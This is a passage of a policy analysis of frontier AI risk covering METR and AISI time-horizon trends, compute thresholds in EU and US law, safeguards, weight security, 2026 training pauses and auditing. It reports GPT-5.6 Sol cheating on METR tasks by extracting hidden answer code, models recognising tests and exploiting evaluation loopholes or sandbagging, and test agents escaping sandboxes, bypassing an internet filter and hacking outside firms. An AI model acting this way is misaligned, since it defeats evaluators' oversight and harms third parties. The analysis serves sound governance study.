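METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives five of them. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
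| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The January values are slightly too high for the newer models. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

The doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. In the January data it was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 (interval 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. It also depends on the choice of tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, and METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

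The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

In June, cheating made one result almost meaningless. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

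- 11.3 hours if each cheating attempt counted as a failure, which is METR's usual rule (interval 5 to 40 hours);
- 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts (interval 13 to 11,400 hours);
- more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work, which shows how little METR could establish from the suite after it discarded the attempts on several long tasks. METR instead used OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

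Outside analysts have found the trend more robust than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous blog post (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in those times as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis also could not rule out that stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time as well.

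The statistician Fithian (2026) raised a different problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finding that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rises steadily with length elsewhere. Developers can therefore extend a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a constant doubling time need not mean constant progress in the underlying ability.

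### AISI's series for cyber tasks

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI applies the same idea to finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. It prefers the 80% horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Under these conditions, AISI put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

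The February estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one is left out. The test itself is a bigger limitation. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do, because AISI found that they gain the most from extra tokens.

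Other measurements show roughly the same pace. AISI used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, ran its own cyber tests with ten security professionals and found a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. However, the three groups use much the same method on many of the same models, so a flaw in the method would affect all their results.

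### What happens during a delay

If the doubling time stays constant, the time horizon grows during a delay by a factor of

2^(delay / doubling time)

In Illinois, for example, the governor signed an audit duty for frontier developers into law in July 2026, and the duty begins about 18 months later, in 2028. If the length of cyber tasks that the best model can complete doubles every 8 months, it will double 2.25 times in that period and grow by a factor of about 4.8. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it will double 3.83 times and grow by a factor of about 14. A best model limited to one-hour tasks at the signing would then be succeeded, by the time the duty begins, by one that could complete tasks of nearly 5 hours at the slower rate or about 14 hours at the faster rate, provided the trend held.

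The published doubling times give very different answers for the same 18 months.

| Series | Doubling time | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, cyber, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 3.6 times |
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 4.8 times |
| METR, software, since 2019 | 196 days | 6.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 8.9 times |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 14 times |
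| METR, software, since 2023 | 131 days | 18 times |
| METR, software, since 2024 | 89 days | about 70 times |

Small changes in the doubling time matter because it is in the exponent. Halving it squares the growth factor, from 14 to about 200, and doubling it reduces the factor to its square root, a little under 4. A legislator who relied on any single row would be claiming more than the data support.

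The factor also describes the length of tasks, and a model that can complete tasks 14 times as long is not necessarily 14 times as dangerous. A delay can be useful because auditors need time to recruit staff and agree on methods, and a developer that expects an audit may improve its practices early. Still, the calculation shows that a legislature can draft a rule for one generation of models and end up applying it to a very different one.

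### The argument from growth to outside checks

The case that the British directors, the Commons committee and the Californian experts make in various forms can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Dangerous capabilities are growing fast.
2. Safeguards, and the tests that measure capabilities, are falling behind.
3. Developers' own claims are not enough to establish that their systems are safe.
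4. Therefore mitigation has to come before serious harm occurs, and somebody outside the company has to check it.

Rapid capability growth and lagging safeguards are the main reasons to act before harm occurs. The main reason for an outside check is the weakness of developers' claims, so someone who doubts the growth figures could still want audits.

### Test scores and real work

The most direct challenge to the claim of rapid growth comes from agents' performance on real research work at Google and OpenAI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam put the 80% time horizon on this work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's series using general test scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam attributes the gap to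 task selection, because researchers can automatically score only clear-cut tasks and most real work is messier. METR makes much the same point about its own tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) nevertheless reports rapid improvement. Between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied widely by type of work. In one breakdown, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run models.

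A rough calculation suggests how both readings can be right. Taking three and six hours as typical task lengths and fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's figures gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2.4 hours in October, so the horizon doubled roughly every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 17 minutes. A curve fitted to two points is crude, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. But they are close to Naam's figure and suggest agents became much more likely to complete long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones.

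Whether the 50% or the 80% horizon matters more depends on the danger. An attacker who can easily try a hundred times may need only one success, so even the 50% horizon could understate the risk of cyberattacks. A company that wants AI to run its research needs reliable work, because an early mistake can ruin the work that follows. The slow growth of the 80% horizon is therefore better evidence against imminent recursive self-improvement than against growing cyber risk.

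METR has since tested public models on longer, more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in November. Capabilities were still growing exponentially on some measures, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on problems that a computer can mark, but it remains uncertain how far the gains carry over to other tasks.

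The gap between tests and practice may be widest in biology. In a randomised trial, researchers assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without help from mid-2025 AI models, and found no statistically significant effect on the main outcome. AISI's finding that models help novices write feasible instructions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they help novices do the laboratory work. However, a trial of this size can miss a moderate effect, especially if few in either group succeed, and the models were more than a year old by late 2026. The result is good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about current models or people who already have some training.

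### Forecasts of progress

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes three plausible paths up to 2030, without choosing between them. Progress could slow or level off because data or energy runs short, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems speed up AI research. Over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, advised on the report, so this range is a reasonable indication of how little specialists agree.

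The best evidence for acceleration comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which ran from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's own research, again with much uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. But according to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. The disagreement matters because money eventually runs out, whereas AI that speeds up research could help produce better AI, which would speed up research further.

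METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. It also cautioned that the earlier rate it used as a baseline might have been unusually low.

Some forecasters now expect far more. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as expecting an intelligence explosion (very rapid recursive self-improvement) in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster that would kill very large numbers of people within six months. Mother Jones described such short timelines as outliers and reported that most people in the AI safety community expected the extreme risks to be a few years away.

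Forecasters have erred in both directions. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a low estimate of 15 hours and a high estimate of 40. By early March, when Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she thought her forecast was much too conservative. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in 2025, agents would by now complete software tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that this overestimated the length of real research tasks by a factor of more than 100. The two errors are consistent with the gap between tests and practice, since Cotra underestimated test scores and the scenario overestimated performance on real work.

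### Safeguards and measurement

The claim that safeguards are falling behind is harder to test because safeguards have no measure equivalent to the time horizon. AISI's jailbreak tests showed that safeguards can improve quickly but remain inadequate. The tests do not show whether the gap between capabilities and safeguards is widening. OpenAI reports that its documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, but this measures effort, not how much safer the models became.

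The evidence that measurement is falling behind is much better. METR and AISI have both run out of tasks that are long enough for the leading models. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release. GPT-5.6 Sol did some of this in METR's tests. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious tendencies. A better-behaved successor might be safer or might have learned to hide its misconduct, and METR thought a traditional test before release could not determine which.

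Poor measurement also weakens part of the case for urgency. If testers cannot measure the newest models reliably, they cannot be sure that capabilities are still doubling every few months. But they can no longer rule this out either, which should worry a government that relies on tests to warn it of danger.

### What developers' claims can establish

METR's study of Anthropic is a useful test of whether companies' own claims are enough. In informal votes, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae, METR treated this as very weak evidence, because staff had answered with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by as much. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an official figure of 1.7 times. METR's estimate on Anthropic's index was higher, at 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8),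 because it included models that the company had not yet released. METR therefore broadly confirmed the official figure, and its study does not show that Anthropic had misled anyone.

The public still has to take much of this on trust. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That worry is plausible, and publishing everything might even increase the danger, but readers cannot tell whether a redaction was justified or merely suited the company.

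OpenAI had similar power over the June evaluation. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed the evaluation's conclusions, but advised readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Mother Jones reported that critics doubted whether METR could act as a check on Anthropic while depending on the company's cooperation.

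These cases support a modest version of the premise. They show that outsiders often cannot tell whether developers' claims are true, even when capable researchers have spent 11 weeks inside the company, but they give no reason to assume that the claims are usually false. OpenAI itself argues that laboratories should have to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. Compulsory publication would help, but companies would still produce their own figures.

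### Acting before the evidence is complete

Governments therefore have to decide with incomplete evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities grow rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues do not try to resolve the dilemma, since their mandate excludes recommendations. They also cover only frontier risks and leave wider concerns such as human rights and fairness to others, including the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published a preliminary report in July 2026.

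The delay calculation is easy to misuse because it quantifies the downside of waiting but leaves out the downsides of acting early. A bad rule can outlast the problem it was meant to solve, and a large company can bear the expense of compliance more easily than a small rival. Anyone who quotes the factor of 14 should also describe the downsides the proposed rule would have if the trend stopped.

Some critics think regulation should address demonstrated harm rather than predictions. Regulators can study a harm that has occurred and design a remedy for it, whereas companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate how powerful their products will become. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily M. Bender take a related view in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (2026), published in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*. They argue that the hacking incidents of summer 2026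 were fundamentally security failures, and that talk of runaway models lets companies shift their own responsibility onto their products.

This approach works well for limited harms that courts or regulators can put right, but badly when the first clear demonstration would be a disaster or when a company has released weights that nobody can recall. Several developers acted on that reasoning in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that these developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The later laboratory trial suggests that the danger from novices may have been smaller than the developers feared, but they could not have known that at the time.

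Gebru and Bender's diagnosis also supports outside checks without relying on a forecast. If the incidents happened because companies secured their systems poorly, somebody independent should inspect how they secure them. The case for inspection holds at any plausible doubling time, but whether a costly restriction, such as a pause in training, is justified depends much more on how fast capabilities are growing and how soon they could cause serious harm.

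Governments could limit the harm from misjudging how fast capabilities will grow by making the heavier duties conditional. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, drew attention to "if-then" commitments, under which a developer takes a specified precaution if a model shows a specified dangerous ability. If progress stalls, the duty never takes effect and places little burden on developers. But a model could acquire the ability without triggering the precaution if it recognises the test or is too capable for the test to measure.

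## Setting risk thresholds and choosing mitigations

An if-then commitment works only if somebody can check the condition and if the precaution lowers the risk. The condition is a threshold, a level of training compute or capability at which extra duties begin. Legislators have mostly chosen compute, which they can write into law as a single number. Developers mostly use capability in their safety policies because it is more closely related to what could cause harm.

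### The legal figures

The EU AI Act sets the lowest of the main compute thresholds. Its current text (European Commission, *Article 51*) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs). A model below this threshold can also qualify if tests show such capabilities, or if the Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Commission intended the figure to capture the most advanced models. The Commission has to amend the figure when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated.

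California's threshold is ten times higher, at more than 10^26 operations. Its law, SB 53, reserves the heavier duties for developers whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A smaller company that trains such a model must still publish a basic report on it and notify the state of critical incidents, but does not have to write a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would therefore have the lighter duties, however dangerous its model.

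New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the figure to a government decree, which sets the same threshold.

### Calculating training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins. For each token of text, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter to make its prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. This gives the approximation

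training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In many recent models, only some of the parameters work on any one token, and the estimate counts only these active parameters. A model with 200 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens would need about

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations

The model's 4.8 × 10^25 training operations are almost five times the European threshold but less than half the 10^26 threshold in California, New York and Korea. The developer would have to assess and reduce systemic risks under EU law, but the frontier duties in the other three would not apply. To reach 10^26 with the same model, the developer would have to train it on about 83 trillion tokens or add 5.2 × 10^25 operations of later training. California explicitly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training that rewards high-scoring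 behaviour), and the EU counts cumulative training compute.

Outsiders can make a similar estimate from a data centre's size. If 100,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they would take about 14 days to train the example model and 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. A government inspector would still have to find out whether all the chips worked on one model, but would not need to test the model or understand how it works.

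SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell early if the law applies to them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can check it. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria, while a capability threshold does badly on at least the first because developers can't test a model's capabilities before training it.

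### What training compute misses

The main weakness of compute as a risk threshold is that the same number of operations can produce very different abilities. Reinforcement learning on hacking exercises might increase a model's dangerous abilities more than a much larger amount of training on ordinary text would. The Californian and European rules count operations from both kinds of training equally.

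Neither rule counts the computing a model does when people use it. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so the example model would use about 10^18 operations to process 2.5 million tokens, the limit AISI sets for each attempt in its cyber tests. That is around one fifty-millionth of the training total. A user who raised this limit a hundredfold could perhaps complete much harder attacks, but the model's legal status would not change. Better tools can also raise a model's success rate without changing its legal status.

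More efficient training methods also make a fixed compute threshold less useful over time. If they halved the compute required for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in three years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model with far less compute than California's threshold. As computing budgets grow, the threshold would also cover more models that are no longer near the frontier.

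A developer can also build a small model with little compute through distillation, which means training it on the answers of a large one. The EU has partly closed this gap. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), developers must also count the operations used to create the original model. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens from a larger one would use only about 10^23 operations, but the total would include the larger model's training. This rule is harder to enforce when the larger model belongs to another company that keeps its compute secret.

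### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold avoids most of these problems because it applies no matter how little compute the model used. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses capability thresholds. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company applied its "AI Safety Level 3" protections to Claude Opus 4 after evaluators found that the model might help novices make biological weapons.

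The same case shows how a developer can change its own rules. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define safety level 4, including the warning signs it would test for, before it reached level 3. It revised this commitment in 2024, and when it released Claude Opus 4, its policy contained general capability thresholds for level 4 but not the detailed warning signs it first promised. Some revision is reasonable, because a 2023 policy could not anticipate everything developers would learn about their models. However, a threshold gives outsiders little protection if the company can rewrite it just as a model approaches it.

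California's SB 53 lets large developers set their own capability thresholds. They must publish a framework that defines these thresholds, apply mitigations based on their test results, and review whether the mitigations are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law itself defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

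Compute thresholds are better suited to deciding which developers must test their models, and capability thresholds to deciding what precautions they must take. The EU's rules come close to this division, since a model can fall under them because of its compute or its capabilities, and its developer must then assess particular risks. But capability tests are hard to do well, because models can sandbag and can outgrow the task suites. A regulator should therefore require some basic precautions, such as securing the weights, for every model above the compute threshold, even if the tests find no dangerous capabilities.

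### Safeguards and limited access

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) does not count risk transfers, such as insurance, as mitigation, because they move the cost of an accident to someone else without making the accident less likely.

Safeguards mainly protect against users who want harmful help. Besides training models to refuse, developers use classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and replies. Attacks by experts are the best test of these safeguards. AISI has eventually broken every system it has tested, so a developer can claim to have made misuse slower and harder, but not impossible.

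Developers also have to measure how often a classifier blocks harmless requests. Suppose 100 of every 10 million requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would block 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. A stricter setting would catch slightly more attackers but block many more legitimate requests from chemists and security staff.

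Developers can limit access to a dangerous function to people with a good reason to use it. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its risk policy. The company limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Defenders in the group can look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have an equally capable tool.

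The developer can check whether limited access works by verifying customers' identities and examining how they use the model. Limited access can fail if an approved customer misuses the model or loses control of an account, or if an outsider breaks the safeguards on the public version and recovers the restricted functions. It also leaves out many legitimate defenders, such as a small hospital that may need security help as much as a large bank does but is less likely to be chosen as a tester.

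### Security of model weights

Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can run it without the developer's classifiers, account checks or monitoring. Weight security therefore protects the other safeguards as well as the company's property. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing some outside software with its own. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought other companies would find problems on a similar scale.

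The number is hard to interpret. It shows that Anthropic looked thoroughly, but also that its systems had contained a great many flaws, some of them probably minor. It doesn't show how many remain. Attempts by hired attackers to steal the weights give better evidence of security, particularly if the attackers have the time and skill of a foreign intelligence service. A company that has never detected a theft may have good security or may have missed one.

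### Containment during training and testing

Containment protects outsiders from a model that acts harmfully before release, when its safeguards may be unfinished. Developers usually run the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access or only a few permitted connections. Isolation matters most in cyber tests, where the developer deliberately asks the model to break into computer systems.

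KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several containment failures in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. Meta blamed a misconfiguration for giving its Muse model internet access during a test. Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository.

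Most of these failures seem to have involved ordinary security mistakes, so better configuration and fewer permitted connections should prevent many of them. Developers can test a sandbox by having people and models try to escape it while staff watch for any contact with a real system. They also need to detect failures quickly, since a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests can break into someone's network even with a very low failure rate. Google disclosed the May intrusions only in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

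### Shutdown powers

If containment fails, someone has to be able to stop the model. The developer can cut off a closed model by shutting down the servers that run it, and can practise doing so. A shutdown is much less effective if the model has copied itself to other computers or if a thief has the weights. The developer must also know that something is wrong. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion about a week before OpenAI publicly attributed it to OpenAI's own systems.

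A government may also want the power to order a shutdown when a company refuses. According to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, earlier Californian proposals would have required a "kill switch" for certain AI systems, but SB 53 left this out. The EU can have a model withdrawn from its market. Officials will hesitate to use either a legal order or a technical switch if hospitals, banks or government offices depend on the model and have no replacement. A realistic shutdown drill should therefore include the model's customers as well as the developer's engineers.

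### The pauses of 2026

A pause gives a developer time to improve its other mitigations, so its value depends mostly on what the developer does with the time. A developer can pause training, testing, internal use or release, and the risks this reduces depend on which one it pauses. Delaying a release protects the public from misuse but does not stop a model from escaping during a test. Delaying training also prevents the new model from being stolen or getting out of control, for as long as the delay lasts.

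OpenAI used several of these in 2026. According to *Path to Astra*, it paused for two weeks in August the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, an agent in training got around an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the company responded by pausing other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. KTVU reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra later that month because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

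On 30 November Amodei published an essay describing three separate delays at Anthropic, which some news coverage ran together:

- Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* gives the dates).
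- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better misuse classifiers, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes from the training delay.
- It limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

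Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay, and that he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The reassignments are better evidence of a serious effort than the delay itself, because waiting alone would not make the company safer.

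The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a strong case for scepticism about Anthropic's delay. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and cannot see when training begins, and Anthropic alone decides whether the work is good enough to resume. The company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October, so the essay's news was partly old. The post still accepts that Anthropic had postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay was probably real, but outsiders could not tell how much it improved safety.

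Six weeks is short compared with the timescale on which the capabilities that worry governments are growing. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows by about 23% in six weeks. Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is therefore a significant commercial sacrifice, but it does not stop the company's rivals.

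Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones, with safety work exempt. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Unlike the six-week delay, this wait would recur with each major new model. If a developer trained one every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of such research for about an eighth of that time, and a 90-day wait for three-quarters of it. The developer could still use the older model for research during the wait, so progress would slow by less than these fractions suggest. The rule would need a clear boundary between safety work and capability work, which Anthropic currently draws for itself.

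Johnson reports that Amodei considered two broader ways to slow development. Governments could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block the training and release of new models until the safeguards are good enough. He preferred blocking because it rewards companies for making their models safer. A limit on computing power would be easier to measure but would apply equally to careful and careless companies.

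### Deciding on open weights before release

Most of these mitigations depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Publishing the weights gives up that control, so the developer has to decide beforehand whether the risk is acceptable, taking into account what others might later do with the model. A useful test would remove the safeguards, retrain the model on dangerous tasks and give it the best tools available. But better tools will probably appear after release, so the developer should leave a margin for error.

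Open weights let researchers examine a model without asking permission, and let users run it cheaply on their own machines without sending private data to the developer. A developer can keep many of these benefits by offering a closed version first, watching how people misuse it for several months, and publishing the weights only if the results are reassuring. The delay also gives defenders time to fix weaknesses that the model can find.

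SB 53 gives little protection against irreversible releases, because it lets developers publish the required report at the same time as the model. This is tolerable for a closed model, which the company can withdraw, but it leaves no time for anyone to read the report and object before an open-weight model is released. The law is stricter about the risk from information that is already public, which developers may disregard only if the information is available from a source other than an AI model. A company therefore cannot dismiss its model's advice on weapons by pointing out that a rival's open-weight model gives the same advice.

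### Who should set the acceptable risk

SB 53 specifies how much harm counts as catastrophic but not how probable the harm must be before a company has to stop. Risk management standards normally require an organisation to set such criteria before it analyses the risk, so that it cannot fit them to the result. Science alone cannot determine these criteria. For example, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of one that kills 50,000 both imply 0.05 expected deaths a year, but a government could reasonably treat the larger accident as worse.

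The main argument for letting developers decide is that they know their models best. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while public bodies verify their claims. This approach suits a field where the evidence changes quickly, and it could produce information for better laws later. Ziosi and colleagues found no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks, so a detailed rule today could well require the wrong measures.

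But developers earn money from releasing models, while much of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. Amodei himself wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". Zvi, a blogger who often writes about AI safety, quoted this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He also pointed out that Anthropic had written one framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate policy of its own, and he worried that a company could satisfy the law on paper without taking the exercise seriously.

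Anthropic has called for a larger government role since June, when it argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for automated AI research. His November proposal would let regulators block the training or internal use of a model as well as its release. This would fill a serious gap, because a model can be stolen or escape before its release.

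Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the officials who would hold such a power. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also feared that large laboratories would write the rules to suit themselves and keep smaller rivals out. The first concern is a good argument for requiring published reasons, time limits and a right of appeal to a court. The second has less force if the rules apply only to the largest developers, though such rules could still deter a small company from growing.

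The Commons committee's view that an accountable government should set the acceptable level of risk is the most convincing, because the decision is partly about whose safety to risk for whose benefit. Developers would still supply most of the evidence and propose the mitigations. President Trump, by contrast, has rejected fixed guardrails in favour of a president's judgement. A president is also accountable to voters, but developers cannot plan for an unwritten limit, and inspectors cannot check whether developers have kept to it.

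## Auditing a frontier AI developer

Once a government or a company has written down a limit, an auditor can check whether the developer keeps to it. In a financial audit, an outside accountant examines a company's confidential records and publishes a conclusion that investors can rely on. Frontier AI has nothing as thorough yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that at the end of 2025 most outside testers had no more access than ordinary customers, produced one-off results, and examined models far more often than they examined the companies themselves. The paper also sets out a detailed plan for full audits. Several contributors work for testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which companies might hire to do this work, and that is a reason to treat their enthusiasm for it with some caution.

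### Internal audit, outside evaluation and the safety case

A company can start with an internal audit department, which checks whether the company's controls work and reports directly to the board, so that the managers it examines cannot easily suppress its findings. Banks and listed companies normally have one. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) suggest in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that an AI developer's internal auditors could examine the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and governance, meaning who can approve or stop a release. Conclusions about the model go out of date fastest, because attackers find new jailbreaks and the developer keeps changing the model. Conclusions about governance last longer and cost less to reach, but they are only indirect evidence of whether a model is dangerous.

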